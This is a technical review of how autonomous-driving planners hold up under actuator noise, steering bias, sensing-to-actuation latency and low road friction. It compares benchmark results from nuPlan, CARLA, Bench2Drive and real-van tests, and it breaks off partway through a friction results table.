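A planner's nuPlan score can fall without more crashes. At the high level, jitter alone changes the acceleration by about 2 m/s² from one step to the next, which could fail the comfort check even if the car stays exactly in its lane. But comfort has only 2 of the 16 units of weight in the score, so failing it removes at most 12.5 points and can't explain most of the 42 points that PlanTF loses. Canevaro and colleagues also show a case where Diffusion Planner, under high drift, moves away from the lane centre over several seconds and crosses into oncoming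 traffic.

### Whether drift is worse than jitter

Canevaro and colleagues conclude that imitation-learned planners can partly correct jitter but cannot recover from drift, because errors in the same direction accumulate. At the high noise level, Diffusion Planner and PlanTF lose about 10 more points under drift than under jitter. However, the comparison matches the two kinds of noise by σ, which means something different in each, so they may not be equally strong.

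For jitter, σ is the size of the error in radians per second, while for drift it is the strength of the random changes that drive the error, in radians per second per square root of a second. The same value of σ therefore produces disturbances of different sizes, and the ratio between those sizes depends on the length of a simulation step.

Canevaro and colleagues do not state the step length. nuPlan's recordings run at 20 frames per second, but Jaeger and colleagues count 150 simulation steps in a 15-second scene, which makes a step 0.1 seconds. At the high level, jitter then turns the wheels by a random 0.03 radians, or 1.7°, in each step. Independent errors add up with the square root of their number, so after ten steps the accumulated error has a standard deviation of 1.7° × √10, or 5.4°. Applying the drift equation in the same way, starting from x = 0, gives these results:

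| Accumulated steering error if nothing corrects it (standard deviation) | After 1 s | After 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Jitter, high level | 5.4° | 12.2° |
| Drift, high level | 5.3° | 17.8° |
| Drift, middle level | 3.5° | 11.9° |

At the same σ, jitter and drift move the wheels equally far in one second, but over five seconds drift moves them almost one and a half times as far. Part of drift's extra damage may therefore come from the larger disturbance rather than its persistence. With steps of 0.05 seconds the mismatch would be larger, because jitter would accumulate to only 3.8° after one second and 8.6° after five, while drift would stay about the same.

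High jitter and middle drift accumulate to nearly the same error over five seconds, so comparing them largely controls for the size of the error. All five planners score higher under middle drift than under high jitter, whether traffic is recorded or reactive. Diffusion Planner, for example, scores 68.0 under middle drift and 63.4 under high jitter.

This doesn't show that drift is harmless. A controller that corrects its course within a second is hardly affected by error that would have accumulated over five. Over one second, comparing at equal σ is fairer, and drift does cause greater losses there. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the error's persistence and size. It also perturbs steering and acceleration together, so it does not show which caused the losses. A future test could set the levels by the accumulated error after a stated time and perturb one command at a time.

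### Why CaRL loses so little

CaRL keeps 93% of its score under high drift, and Canevaro and colleagues think this is probably due to reinforcement learning. CaRL randomly varies its own commands during training, so it often goes slightly off course and learns to return. This explanation is plausible, and the random variations resemble the jitter in the test. But CaRL also differs from the other four planners in how its output reaches the wheels, which could contribute to the result.

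The other four planners depend on a tracking controller, but CaRL does not. It outputs an acceleration and a target steering angle, and a fixed formula converts the angle into a steering rate. The noise enters after the tracking controller or the formula, so only CaRL corrects it directly rather than through a tracking controller.

The conversion formula could matter a great deal. Jaeger and colleagues describe it only as a discrete-time derivative. If it takes the difference between the target angle and the wheels' present angle, it removes the whole accumulated steering error at every step:

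```
steering rate = (target angle − present angle) / Δt
next angle    = present angle + Δt · (steering rate + noise)
              = target angle + Δt · noise
```

Under high jitter, CaRL's steering error would then never exceed the contribution of a single step, about 1.7°, whereas an uncorrected error reaches 5.4° after one second. An LQR controller corrects the error more gradually because it weighs tracking error against control effort. If the formula instead takes the difference between two successive targets, the error remains and the network has to correct it. The network has the information to do so because its inputs include its last steering command and the current steering angle.

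PDM-Closed, which does not use imitation learning, loses 22 points under high drift. The imitation-learned planners PLUTO, Diffusion Planner and PlanTF lose 29, 37 and 42 points. Their additional losses of 7 to 20 points may well reflect imitation learning's difficulty with recovery, though the same tracking controller can also lower different planners' scores by different amounts, as LAD's results showed. The gap between CaRL and PDM-Closed could come from reinforcement learning, direct control of the wheels, or both.

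The results at the low drift level suggest that the tracking controller is the main source of the losses. With recorded traffic, PDM-Closed loses 4.4 points and the three planners with imitation-learned components lose between 5.0 and 5.6, despite very different training. CaRL, the only planner without a tracking controller, loses 0.7. The pattern is less clear with reactive traffic, where the other four lose between 2.2 and 8.0 points.

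CaRL also has the advantage that its nominal scores come from the version that was tuned to nuPlan's metric and trained on a billion samples. Canevaro and colleagues leave open how much of its robustness comes from the reward, closed-loop training or the flexibility of the policy. Two more runs would help settle this. One would send the human driver's recorded path through the tracking controller under the same noise, which would show how many points the controller loses when the plan is good. The other would train CaRL to output trajectories.

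### New cities and realistic noise

Canevaro and colleagues repeated the test on 1,182 scenes that they had converted from drone recordings of four German cities and San Francisco. They write that noise adds to the difficulty of these new places and that CaRL's advantage is even more pronounced there. Under high drift, CaRL's lead over the next best planner was 27.7 points, compared with 16.6 on Val14. But its lead on the new scenes was already 24.5 points without any noise.

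High drift lowers every planner's score by less in the new cities. PDM-Closed loses 7 points instead of 22, and PlanTF loses 11 instead of 42. This is partly because scenes that already score zero cannot score lower. The scoring rules are also more lenient, to allow for the way people drive in narrow, crowded streets. They let a car stray up to 3 metres outside the drivable area, compared with 0.3 metres on Val14. The relaxed limit is reasonable for testing how planners handle pedestrians, but it hides much of the sideways drift that steering noise causes.

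Canevaro and colleagues call their noise models "standardized stress-test proxies" and say that they did not aim to copy specific hardware faults. They give wheel misalignment and crosswinds as examples of what drift represents. The drift error fades within half a second, so it can represent a gust of wind, which builds up and dies away, but it cannot reproduce the standing offset caused by misalignment, which is a constant bias.

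The high level is also severe, since a steering error of 5.4° at 10 m/s produces a sideways acceleration of about 3.4 m/s², as much as a fairly sharp bend. The feedback loop in a production car's power steering should keep random errors in the steering rate from accumulating like this. The low level, at which no planner loses more than 6 points with recorded traffic, may be closer to a well-maintained car, but none of the three levels is based on measurements of a real steering system.

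### Training through a model of the actuators

*Beyond Planning* studies errors that stay constant during a drive and presents a learned controller to correct them. Its system, DIVA, uses the planner from TF++, an established end-to-end policy, and replaces TF++'s PID controller with the learned one.

Wang and colleagues fitted a detailed vehicle model to driving experiments with CARLA's car. The model includes rate limits, gear changes, tyre forces and the lag of the engine and brakes. In training, the learned controller's commands pass through this model, and the loss compares the resulting positions, headings and speeds with the expert's over the next two seconds. The model is differentiable, so the training algorithm can compute how a small change in a command would change the motion. The controller therefore learns which commands make the car follow the expert's path, without having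 to copy the expert's pedal and steering movements.

Controllers trained to copy the expert's commands drive worse in closed loop, even though they match the expert more closely. A version of DIVA trained this way matched the expert's steering better than any other variant, but its driving score was 7.4 points lower on 52 difficult routes.

On all 220 Bench2Drive routes without perturbations, DIVA scores 86.7 and the same planner with the PID controller scores 83.8. The difference is within the usual variation between CARLA runs. DIVA has a larger effect on how smoothly the car drives, which the driving score doesn't measure. With DIVA, mean jerk falls from 16.7 to 8.9 m/s³, and the car switches its brakes on or off 15 times a minute instead of 43. On the 52 difficult routes, which Wang and colleagues chose in advance because they demand more of steering and speed control, DIVA scores 69.3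 and the PID controller 60.1, a difference of 9.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 16.6).

They also trained a version through a kinematic bicycle model instead of the detailed one. Its driving score on the 52 routes was 68.6, almost the same as DIVA's, but its mean jerk was 16.2 m/s³, compared with 10.8 m/s³ for DIVA. A team that looked only at nominal driving scores would conclude that the vehicle model makes no difference.

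### What a disturbance observer can correct

DIVA's disturbance observer runs 20 times a second alongside the controller. It feeds the latest command into the vehicle model, predicts the car's speed and yaw rate (how fast its heading changes), and compares the prediction with the measured values. If the car keeps turning left more than predicted, the estimated steering bias grows. Comparing predicted and measured speed gives an estimate of unexplained acceleration. An unscented Kalman filter, a statistical method, determines how much of each discrepancy to count as a lasting disturbance and how much as measurement noise. The learned controller receives the two estimates as additional inputs.

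Two measurements cannot identify every possible cause, so the observer combines causes that have the same effect:

```
steering:       b̄ = b + (G − 1)·c
acceleration:   d̄ = d + (E/M − 1)·a_engine + (B/M − 1)·a_brake − g·sin γ
```

Here b is the steering bias, G the steering gain and c the present steering command. In the second line, d is any other disturbance in acceleration, E and B are the strengths of the engine and brakes relative to the model, M is the relative mass, a_engine and a_brake are the accelerations the model predicts from each (negative for the brakes), g is gravitational acceleration, and γ is the slope of the road. A heavy load, a weak engine and a hill all make the car accelerate less than the model predicts, and the throttle can be chosen without knowing which is responsible.

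A gain error is harder to correct than a bias because its effect changes with the command. If the steering delivers 80% of what the controller requests, the error b̄ is zero on a straight road and grows as the car enters a bend. The observer's estimate from the straight is then wrong, and the observer has to update it while the car is turning.

The observer freezes its estimate in situations that carry no useful information, such as steering at very low speed. It also freezes the estimate after a sudden jump in speed, because a collision would otherwise look like a disturbance. It has no protection against a constant error in the yaw-rate sensor, which on a straight road would look just like a steering bias.

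### Constant errors on the road in CARLA

Wang and colleagues changed the simulated car's mass, steering gain, engine torque, brake torque and tyre friction, and added a steering bias or dead time. They applied 16 of these perturbations on 16 routes with junctions, curves, lane changes, motorway driving, stop-and-go driving and emergency braking. Except for emergency braking, these routes have no traffic. They then tested four kinds of perturbation, each at one level, on the 52 difficult routes with traffic.

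Five controllers followed the same planner: DIVA with the observer's estimates, DIVA without them, the PID controller, a PID controller that subtracts the estimated disturbance, and a model predictive controller. The model predictive controller uses the same vehicle model and observer, and simulates 1,024 possible command sequences at every step to find the best one.

DIVA stayed closest to the lane centre under all 16 perturbations and in the nominal condition. On the difficult routes with traffic, it had the highest driving score and the smallest lateral error under every perturbation tested. When the steering had too little gain or a constant bias, DIVA and the PID controller with the observer degraded least. The plain PID controller and DIVA without the estimates moved much further from the lane centre, and their driving scores fell substantially.

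In one left turn at a junction, the steering had a bias of 10% of full lock, or about 6° at the wheels at 20 km/h. The observer estimated this bias within a quarter of a second, and the controllers that used the estimate completed the turn. The plain PID controller left the lane and crashed after 6.3 seconds, and DIVA without the estimates also hit roadside objects.

Domain randomisation in DIVA's training did not replace a measurement of how the particular car responds. Without the estimates, DIVA still failed when the steering was wrong, even though the car had random deviations in its steering, engine, brakes and mass in half of the training samples, and the network received no estimate in 30% of all samples. Its feedback consists of the current speed and a briefly averaged yaw rate, with no record of earlier commands, so it had little to infer the deviation from.

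In the nominal condition, where nothing perturbs the car, the observer has no measurable benefit. DIVA scores 69.3 on the 52 routes with it and 70.0 without it, a difference well within the noise. Engineers who tested only in this condition would have no reason to include an observer.

The model predictive controller's ranking also depended on the test. Without traffic, it had the highest driving score in most conditions, but on the full benchmark with traffic and no perturbations, it scored 79.6, the lowest of the four systems tested. Wang and colleagues explain that it tries to follow the whole planned path over the next two seconds, including the distant part, which a learned planner often gets wrong. This controller would have ranked first in a test of tracking alone, even though it does worst when following a realistic plan.

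All of these tests were run in CARLA. Apart from the perturbation, the simulated car behaves almost exactly as the observer's model predicts, because the model was fitted to that car. A physical car would also differ in ways the model has no variable for, and Wang and colleagues leave transfer to real vehicles for future work.

### Friction and dead time

Wang and colleagues report that DIVA cannot compensate for a change in friction because the observer has no estimate of it. Lower grip changes the car's motion only when the tyres are near their limit, and those moments are too brief for the observer to measure friction. During ordinary driving, a car on a slippery road has almost the same speed and yaw rate as one on a dry road.

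The friction range in DIVA's training was also less demanding than it appears. The tyres of CARLA's car can produce sideways forces of 2.4 to 2.65 times the load on them, while a factor of about 1.0 counts as excellent grip on a real road. DIVA trained with friction reduced to as little as 40% of the simulated car's normal value, which is still a factor of about 1.0. Even the most slippery road in its training therefore had the grip of very good dry asphalt.

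Dead time changed the ranking of the controllers. The PID controller with the observer, one of the best under steering bias, became much less accurate and smooth when the actuators responded late, while DIVA stayed stable. A likely reason is that the observer's model includes almost no delay. When the car does not turn at once, the observer treats the missing response as a disturbance, and the PID controller fully compensates by steering harder. The original command and the correction then both take effect, and the car turns too far.

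DIVA receives the same misleading estimate but can give it less weight, since its network learned from noisy estimates and does not simply subtract them. The deviations in its training did not include dead time. Wang and colleagues attribute its stability to planning a sequence of commands and revising it at every step. Its training may also have helped, because the camera and lidar data arrived a quarter or half a second late in 30% of samples.

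## Delay between seeing and acting

Actuator dead time is only the last part of the delay between an event on the road and the car's response to it. The whole delay has four parts:

- **Sensing:** the camera exposes a frame and sends it to the computer. A policy with several cameras may have to wait for the slowest one.
- **Inference:** the computer prepares the images and runs the network.
- **Transmission:** the software converts the network's output into a message and passes it to the tracking controller or the actuators.
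- **Actuator response:** the dead time of the steering, engine or brakes, plus the time they then take to move.

End-to-end latency runs until the command reaches the actuator, so it excludes the actuator's own response time. Papers on driving policies often give only the inference time, which can be a small part of the total. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, measured each stage on an electric van fitted with three action cameras. One of their policies, LTF, took 0.06 seconds for inference, but the median time from the exposure of the oldest of its three images to the finished plan was 0.77 seconds. Of that, 0.63 seconds passed before the last image arrived. A faster neural network would therefore have shortened this van's delay very little, though cameras built for cars may well be faster.

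### Why a simulator that waits has no delay

CARLA's benchmarks run in synchronous mode, in which the clock stops while the policy computes, so inference takes no simulated time. The simulator then applies the new command and advances by one fixed step, usually 0.05 seconds, as *Software-Hardware Co-Optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes.

Sensing and transmission also take no simulated time, because the simulation clock is paused while they happen. The only remaining delay is any built into the vehicle model, such as the steering rate limit of CARLA's car.

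CARLA has an asynchronous mode, in which the simulation keeps running while the policy computes. Ji and colleagues avoided it because the simulator and the policy don't share a clock in that mode, so frames can get lost and runs can crash. Researchers who study delay usually use synchronous mode and have the simulated car follow its old command for a set time before the new one takes effect.

### What half a second costs

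At 15 m/s, a car with a delay of 0.5 seconds drives 7.5 metres on old information. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, add this distance to the braking distance:

```
d_stop = v² / (2·a_max) + v·L
```

Here v is the speed, a_max is the strongest possible braking and L is the delay. With braking of 8 m/s², a car at 15 m/s stops in 14.1 metres without delay and in 21.6 metres with a delay of half a second. At 5 m/s, the same delay increases the distance from 1.6 to 4.1 metres. The delay adds fewer metres at the lower speed but more than doubles the stopping distance.

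Delay affects steering differently because steering is corrected continuously. If the car is weaving slowly about the lane centre, a prompt correction pushes it back towards the centre, but one that comes half a weave late pushes it further out, and the weave grows. Control engineers express this delay as a phase angle, where one full weave is 360°.

The frequency that matters most is the crossover, at which the gain around the feedback loop has fallen to 1. If a steering loop has its crossover at 2 rad/s, one weave at this frequency lasts 3.1 seconds, and half a second of delay costs

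```
phase loss = 2 rad/s × 0.5 s = 1 rad ≈ 57°
```

The loop's phase margin is the extra lag at crossover that would make it unstable, and engineers commonly design for 45° to 60°. This delay adds 57° of lag, so a car with a 60° margin would have 3° left and would weave for a long time after every disturbance. With a 45° margin, the weave would grow until the car left its lane.

| Delay | Distance driven at 15 m/s | Phase lost at 2 rad/s |
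|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.5 m | 11° |
| 0.2 s | 3.0 m | 23° |
| 0.5 s | 7.5 m | 57° |
| 1.0 s | 15.0 m | 115° |

Gentler steering makes the control loop more tolerant of delay. If the crossover frequency is 1 rad/s, a half-second delay reduces the phase margin by only 29°, but the car takes about twice as long to return to its lane.

### Driving with late commands

In *SWIFT*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested their end-to-end policy of the same name on Bench2Drive with three different delays. The policy receives the camera images and the car's state, and its command takes effect after the delay. Until then, the simulated car keeps its previous steering, throttle and brake. The policy starts its next decision only when the new command takes effect. They tested each delay on all 220 routes with three random seeds, for 660 runs per delay.

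| Delay | Driving score | Retention | Successful runs out of 660 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard protocol) | 80.30 | 100% | 372 |
| 100 ms | 75.62 | 94% | 344 |
| 500 ms | 50.24 | 63% | 110 |
| 1,000 ms | 11.32 | 14% | 6 |

SWIFT takes 109.9 ms to compute a decision, so the score of 75.62 better estimates its real-time driving than the headline score of 80.30. The standard protocol leaves out a much longer delay for slower policies. UniDrive-WM takes 2.5 seconds per decision and scores 79.31, about one point less than SWIFT, in a simulator that waits for both. The comparison includes no delayed run of UniDrive-WM, but SWIFT could barely drive with a delay less than half as long.

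The longer delays also reduce how often the policy makes decisions. At 100 ms it still makes ten a second, as in the standard protocol, so the loss of 4.7 points comes from the delay alone. At 500 ms it makes only two a second. The information behind each command is then 0.5 seconds old when the command takes effect and 1.0 seconds old when the next command replaces it, for an average of 0.75 seconds.

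Wang and colleagues conclude that closed-loop driving requires a latency of no more than about 100 ms. Their results do not establish this limit, because they tested no latencies between 100 and 500 ms and did not train the policy to expect late commands.

Weng and Yun tested shorter delays in CARLA with a policy that turns a single camera image and the car's speed into driving commands. They ran each configuration 12 times, once for each combination of four routes (two in each of two towns) and three traffic densities. For delays of 100 ms or more, they too set the interval between decisions equal to the delay and held the old command until the new one was ready.

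With delays of up to 100 ms, 92% to 100% of runs (at least 11 of 12) reached the end of the route. Collisions rose sharply at 150 ms. At 200 ms, at most one run in 12 (about 8%) finished, and 83% to 100% had a collision.

### Why the two thresholds differ

Weng and Yun's policy almost never finished a route with a 200 ms delay, while SWIFT kept 63% of its driving score at 500 ms. Part of the difference arises because a driving score, unlike route completion, includes the distance covered before a failure. If only successful runs count, SWIFT's retention at 500 ms falls to 30%.

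Route length matters for the same reason. Bench2Drive's routes are about 150 metres long. If half the cars complete 150 metres without failing, only about 6% will complete 600 metres at the same rate of failure. A policy can therefore look much worse on long routes even if it makes no more mistakes per metre.

Speed alone could account for a difference of this size, because a car travels as far in 200 ms at 10 m/s as in 500 ms at 4 m/s. Sharper steering could also account for it. With a phase margin of 60°, a control loop with its crossover at 2 rad/s becomes unstable at a delay of about 0.52 seconds, and one with its crossover at 5 rad/s becomes unstable at about 0.21 seconds. SWIFT plans a four-second trajectory for a tracking controller to follow, which may well produce gentler steering than Weng and Yun's policy does. This explanation is plausible but untested. It would also fit the sudden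 failure between 100 and 200 ms, since weaving dies out when the delay is just below the stability limit and grows when it is just above.

Both groups keep applying the old command during the delay, so this does not explain why their results differ. It makes both tests harsher than driving a car whose tracking controller keeps correcting the steering while the policy computes. Weng and Yun ran each route only once at each traffic density, so their exact threshold is uncertain, but a fall from at least 11 finished runs to at most one is too large to be chance. A latency limit from either experiment applies only at similar speeds, on similar routes and with the same rule for what the car does while it waits.

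### Fewer decisions and uneven computing times

Ji and colleagues ran a small version of UniAD on Bench2Drive at fixed rates between 1 and 30 decisions a second. Its driving score rose from 32.85 at one decision a second to 39.53 at 20 and 40.63 at 24, then levelled off. Scores at neighbouring rates differ by less than the usual variation between CARLA runs, so only the overall trend is informative.

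At one decision a second, UniAD keeps 83% of the score it gets at 20 decisions a second, while SWIFT keeps 14% of its score with a one-second delay. The difference may come from how UniAD was tested. Ji and colleagues convert the inference time into a number of simulation steps and hold a command for that long, but they don't make clear whether each new command also arrives late. If it takes effect at once, the test reduces the decision rate without adding a delay. UniAD also does less driving that a delay could disrupt, since Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that it stands still nearly half the time in the default harness.

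In a second test, Ji and colleagues measured the inference time of every frame and advanced the simulation by that amount. UniAD averaged 2.3 decisions a second and scored 30.69, lower than its score at a steady one decision a second. VAD scored 31.92, compared with a published 42.35. The score of TCP, a lighter policy that made 20 decisions a second, hardly changed.

UniAD's computing time varies between frames. When one of its modules, OccFormer, predicts a possible collision, a further routine adjusts the path and takes more than 150 ms. The car therefore tends to respond most slowly when there is an obstacle ahead. Removing OccFormer raised the score under measured latency by 17%, to about 36. That gain of 5 points is close to the variation between runs, but a simulator that pauses while the controller computes would miss any effect of these delays. An average inference time also hides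 the slow frames, which is a reason to report a high percentile as well.

### A deadline met only on inference time

Huang and colleagues wanted to know which published policies could drive their van. The van's controller recalculates the steering every 10 ms from the newest plan and the current position. They required each new plan to be ready within 1.2 seconds of the latest camera image it used. DriveVA, a policy built on a video-generating network, scored highest of the candidates on NAVSIM. Inference took 0.95 seconds in the laboratory and 1.03 seconds on the van, so DriveVA appeared to meet the deadline.

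DriveVA took a median of 1.50 seconds to turn an image into a plan, and never less than 1.40 seconds. Adjusting, compressing and transferring the image took 0.12 seconds before inference began. Decoding, further preparation and publishing took another 0.34 seconds. New plans arrived only every 1.5 seconds, so an image was 1.5 seconds old when the van began to use the plan based on it, and about 3 seconds old when the next plan arrived. The median age of the image behind the plan in use was 2.26 seconds.

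The table gives the median times Huang and colleagues measured with the van parked and how often each policy then completed a 143-metre route with a right turn at up to 4 m/s.

| Policy | Inference, laboratory | Inference, van | End to end, van | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 0.07 s | 0.05 s | 0.72 s | 5 of 5 |
| Latent-WAM | not measured | 0.11 s | 0.82 s | 5 of 5 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 0.49 s | 0.56 s | 0.88 s | 4 of 5 |
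| ReCogDrive | 0.51 s | 0.74 s | 1.15 s | 0 of 5 |
| DriveVA | 0.95 s | 1.03 s | 1.52 s | 0 of 5 |

The stages outside inference added 0.3 to 0.7 seconds of delay to every policy. Inference time also varied between computers with the same model of graphics card. With nothing else running, ReCogDrive was 22% slower on the van than in the laboratory. With the van's display tools switched on, its median time rose to 1.33 seconds.

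A published inference time is therefore a lower bound on the delay between seeing and acting, so it can show that a policy is too slow for a particular car but not that it is fast enough. SWIFT's 109.9 ms is also a lower bound, because the timing starts when the images are already in the computer's memory. With the extra time that Huang and colleagues found on their van, SWIFT would be closer to its 500 ms result than to its 100 ms result.

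Huang and colleagues judged the policies by their 95th-percentile end-to-end latency, and DriveVA and ReCogDrive missed the deadline. Both also failed every trip, but this does not show that delay caused the failures, especially for ReCogDrive, which missed the deadline by only 4 ms. In earlier runs with DriveVA at walking pace, the safety driver took over seven times. A rater who did not know which controller was active attributed one takeover to an outdated command, four to bad plans and two to outside causes.

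A direct test of delay gives a clearer picture. Huang and colleagues held back LTF's finished plans for a set time on the same 143-metre route:

| Added delay | Median age of the plan's image | Trips completed | Steering-wheel speed (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 s | 5 of 5 | 25°/s |
| 0.5 s | 1.59 s | 3 of 3 | 27°/s |
| 1.0 s | 2.34 s | 3 of 3 | 40°/s |
| 2.0 s | 3.88 s | 0 of 2 | 80°/s |

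LTF completed the route using images about as old as those DriveVA planned from in the earlier runs, so DriveVA's failures were probably due in large part to the plans themselves. At the longest delay, LTF's steering wheel swung further and further, up to 220°, as expected of a feedback loop that has lost its phase margin.

### Following an old plan from a current position

LTF tolerated a much longer delay than SWIFT did in simulation. The van drove slowly on a quiet access road, but it also followed a plan instead of holding a command. If a car holds a command whose acceleration is wrong by Δa, its position error grows as ½·Δa·t². A controller that follows a plan can compare the plan with the car's current position and correct this error every 10 ms, even if the plan is old.

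Huang and colleagues found the same contrast in CARLA. They set a deadline of 0.5 seconds for SimLingo, a policy that takes about 0.6 seconds to produce a plan, and kept applying the last command whenever a plan was late. The car collided on 80% to 90% of routes. In another test, they froze the camera images in random bursts of up to three seconds but let the policies keep planning with the current speed and position. Collisions stayed near their normal level, though the policies received fresh images between bursts.

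This remedy works only until the plan runs out. LTF's plans cover four seconds, and with two seconds of added delay, the van's plan had already run out 44% of the time. An old plan also doesn't account for a pedestrian who has stepped into the road since the camera took the image.

### Slow and fast networks side by side

SWIFT's design addresses this problem by dividing the work between two graphics processors. A large video network interprets the scene in the background and updates its result once a second. A much smaller network decides every 0.1 seconds, using the latest finished result together with current images from all cameras. The background information is between 1.0 and 1.9 seconds old when the small network uses it. Wang and colleagues state three conditions for the timing:

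```
T_p ≥ T_u + τ_w,    τ_w ≤ T_u,    τ_a ≤ Δ
```

In SWIFT, the large network learns to predict T_p (2.0 seconds) ahead. It updates every T_u (1.0 seconds), and each update takes τ_w (0.94 seconds). SWIFT meets the first two conditions but narrowly misses the third, because the small network needs τ_a (0.11 seconds) for a decision and has only Δ (0.1 seconds) available.

SWIFT is trained to handle old background information. Its large network learns to predict the coming seconds, and its small network trains on background information of every age it will receive. On NAVSIM, with background information 1.5 seconds old, SWIFT scored 90.9 when the large network was trained to predict two seconds ahead and 89.2 when it was trained to predict only one. Current images matter more for sudden events. When Wang and colleagues withheld them on Bench2Drive, the driving score fell by 10.8 points and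 the success rate in emergency braking fell from 88% to 62%.

A synchronous version, in which the small network waits for the large one, takes 0.93 seconds per decision on NAVSIM and scores 93.9. The asynchronous version takes 0.20 seconds and scores 94.0 to 94.2. NAVSIM does not penalise slow computation, so these scores show only that using older background information does not hurt performance. The evidence that speed helps comes from the delay test on Bench2Drive, where SWIFT scored 75.62 with a 100 ms delay and 11.32 with a 1,000 ms delay. This comparison is indirect because the test delays the fast version instead of running the synchronous one, which might cope better if its training included late commands.

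Adding asynchronous planning to a finished policy has worked badly so far. Huang and colleagues tried three wrappers that let an existing policy plan in the background. Two failed before completing a route. With the third, the car covered 7% of the route on average and collided every time.

Weng and Yun reduce the computing time instead, with a network that accepts images of two sizes. Smaller images take less time to process but make traffic lights harder to recognise. With delays between 50 and 100 ms, a policy that used only small images ran 42 red lights. Switching to full-size images near traffic lights reduced this to 15, and every run still reached the end of its route. The switch used traffic-light positions supplied by the simulator, which a real car would need to take from a map.

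Training on delayed data can also teach a policy to extrapolate, such as by assuming that the car ahead will keep its speed. Such extrapolation may be one reason DIVA stayed stable under actuator dead time. But Huang and colleagues prove that this training cannot recover anything that depends on events during the delay. If a child runs into the road after the camera takes an image, the policy cannot respond until a later image arrives.

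## Changes in road friction

Ice can add more than 50 metres to the stopping distance of a car at 15 m/s, far more than half a second of delay does. The friction coefficient μ is around 1 on very good dry asphalt, often 0.5 to 0.7 in the wet, and between 0.1 and 0.3 on ice or packed snow. On a level road, it sets the strongest possible braking and the tightest possible turn:

```
braking:   a ≤ μg        stopping distance = v² / (2μg)
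turning:   v²/r ≤ μg     highest speed in a bend = √(μgr)
```

Here v is the speed, r the radius of the bend and g gravitational acceleration. The car's mass cancels out of both limits.

| | μ = 1 | μ = 0.5 | μ = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance from 15 m/s | 11 m | 23 m | 64 m |
| Highest speed in a bend of 30 m radius | 17 m/s | 12 m/s | 7 m/s |

These figures apply to a car that only brakes or only turns. A car that does both at once has to divide the same grip between them, a limit that engineers call the friction circle:

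```
√(F_x² + F_y²) ≤ μ·F_z
```

A tyre's force along the direction of the wheel, F_x, and its sideways force, F_y, are limited by √(F_x² + F_y²) ≤ μF_z, where μ is the friction coefficient and F_z is the load on the tyre. At 6 m/s in a bend of 30-metre radius, a car needs 1.2 m/s² of sideways acceleration. At μ = 0.18 the road can supply about 1.8 m/s² in total, which leaves only 1.3 m/s² for braking. On the dry road, the same bend leaves 9.7 m/s².

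A tyre saturates when it reaches the edge of the friction circle. It then slides, and turning the wheel further produces no more sideways force. If the front tyres saturate first, the car runs wide, and if the rear tyres do, it can spin. A policy that has learned to steer harder whenever the car runs wide therefore can't correct a skid that way, and if it also brakes, it uses up grip the car needs for turning.

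A kinematic bicycle model has no μ, so road friction does not affect the simulated car. If a policy brakes at 8 m/s² from 15 m/s, the car stops in 14 metres on any road. It also follows the 30-metre-radius bend at 15 m/s, although a physical car at that speed on a road with μ = 0.18 could not follow a bend with a radius below 127 metres. The benchmark score is therefore the same on both roads.

Suppose a lorry is standing 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s. On dry asphalt the car has plenty of room to stop. At μ = 0.18 it hits the lorry at about 9 m/s, even if it immediately brakes as hard as the road allows. Training with a kinematic model does not teach a policy to brake earlier on slippery roads.

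### Why friction is hard to measure before a skid

A rolling tyre produces sideways force by running at a slip angle, pointing slightly away from its direction of travel. For their simulated car, He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limit*, use a standard formula for this force. Up to the point of sliding, its size is

```
F_y = C·z − (C·z)² / (3μF_z) + (C·z)³ / (27μ²F_z²)
```

where z is the tangent of the slip angle and C is the tyre's cornering stiffness. At small angles the first term dominates, and it does not contain μ. The tyre therefore behaves almost the same on ice as on asphalt until it approaches its limit. For a tyre with a stiffness of 16 times its load per radian, a plausible value for a small car, the formula gives these slip angles:

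| Sideways acceleration | Slip angle at μ = 1 | Slip angle at μ = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 g | 0.18° | 0.20° |
| 0.10 g | 0.37° | 0.46° |
| 0.15 g | 0.57° | 0.87° |
| 0.17 g | 0.65° | 1.20° |
| above 0.18 g | keeps growing gradually | the tyre slides |

In a gentle lane correction at 0.05 g, the slip angles on the two roads differ by less than 0.02°. At 10 m/s, that is a difference in sideways speed of about 3 millimetres per second, which a crosswind or a slight tilt of the road could easily mask. By the time the difference is obvious, the car on ice is using most of its grip. This is why DIVA's disturbance observer had no estimate of friction.

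A policy that relies on the car's motion to detect ice will usually detect it too late. Cameras, air temperature or reports from other cars can give an earlier but indirect warning.

### The same traffic on 21 different roads

*SceneFactory-3D* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator that computes the force at each wheel and limits it by the friction circle. The simulator runs many copies of a traffic scene in parallel. Matched copies have the same vehicles, starting positions, routes and controllers, and differ only in the road.

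The test takes place on a straight two-lane road whose right lane closes after 150 metres. Five of the 12 vehicles start in the closing lane and have to merge between the 50-metre and 110-metre marks. The other seven start in the open lane. The slippery patch covers only the closing lane, from 40 to 180 metres. A vehicle passes if it crosses a line at 170 metres without first hitting another vehicle, leaving the road or entering the closed section. The same controller drives all 12 vehicles, so the results apply to a group of identical drivers.

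The 21 conditions are a flat reference road with μ = 1, eight lower friction levels from 0.70 to 0.05, eight slopes from 4% uphill to 8% downhill, and four combinations of slope and low friction. Zhu and colleagues trained three families of policies by reinforcement learning:

- **Normal roads:** training on flat roads with good grip.
- **Varied roads:** the same policies after further training on slippery patches and hills, a form of domain randomisation.
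- **Varied roads with preview:** the same further training, but the policy also receives the exact friction and slope at six points up to 40 metres ahead.

Training each family with four random seeds gave 12 policies, and each policy ran on 1,024 copies of the scene per condition. Two classical controllers also ran on 32 copies: IDM-17, which combines a car-following rule with a simple steering rule, and PDM-Closed-17, an adaptation of the rule-based planner PDM-Closed.

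| Controller | Vehicles that pass, μ = 1 | Change at μ = 0.35 | Change at μ = 0.18 | Change at μ = 0.08 and 0.05 (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal roads (learned) | 81% | −27 points | −57 | −69 |
| Varied roads (learned) | 87% | −12 | −49 | −70 |
| Varied roads with preview (learned) | 86% | −5 | −26 | −65 |
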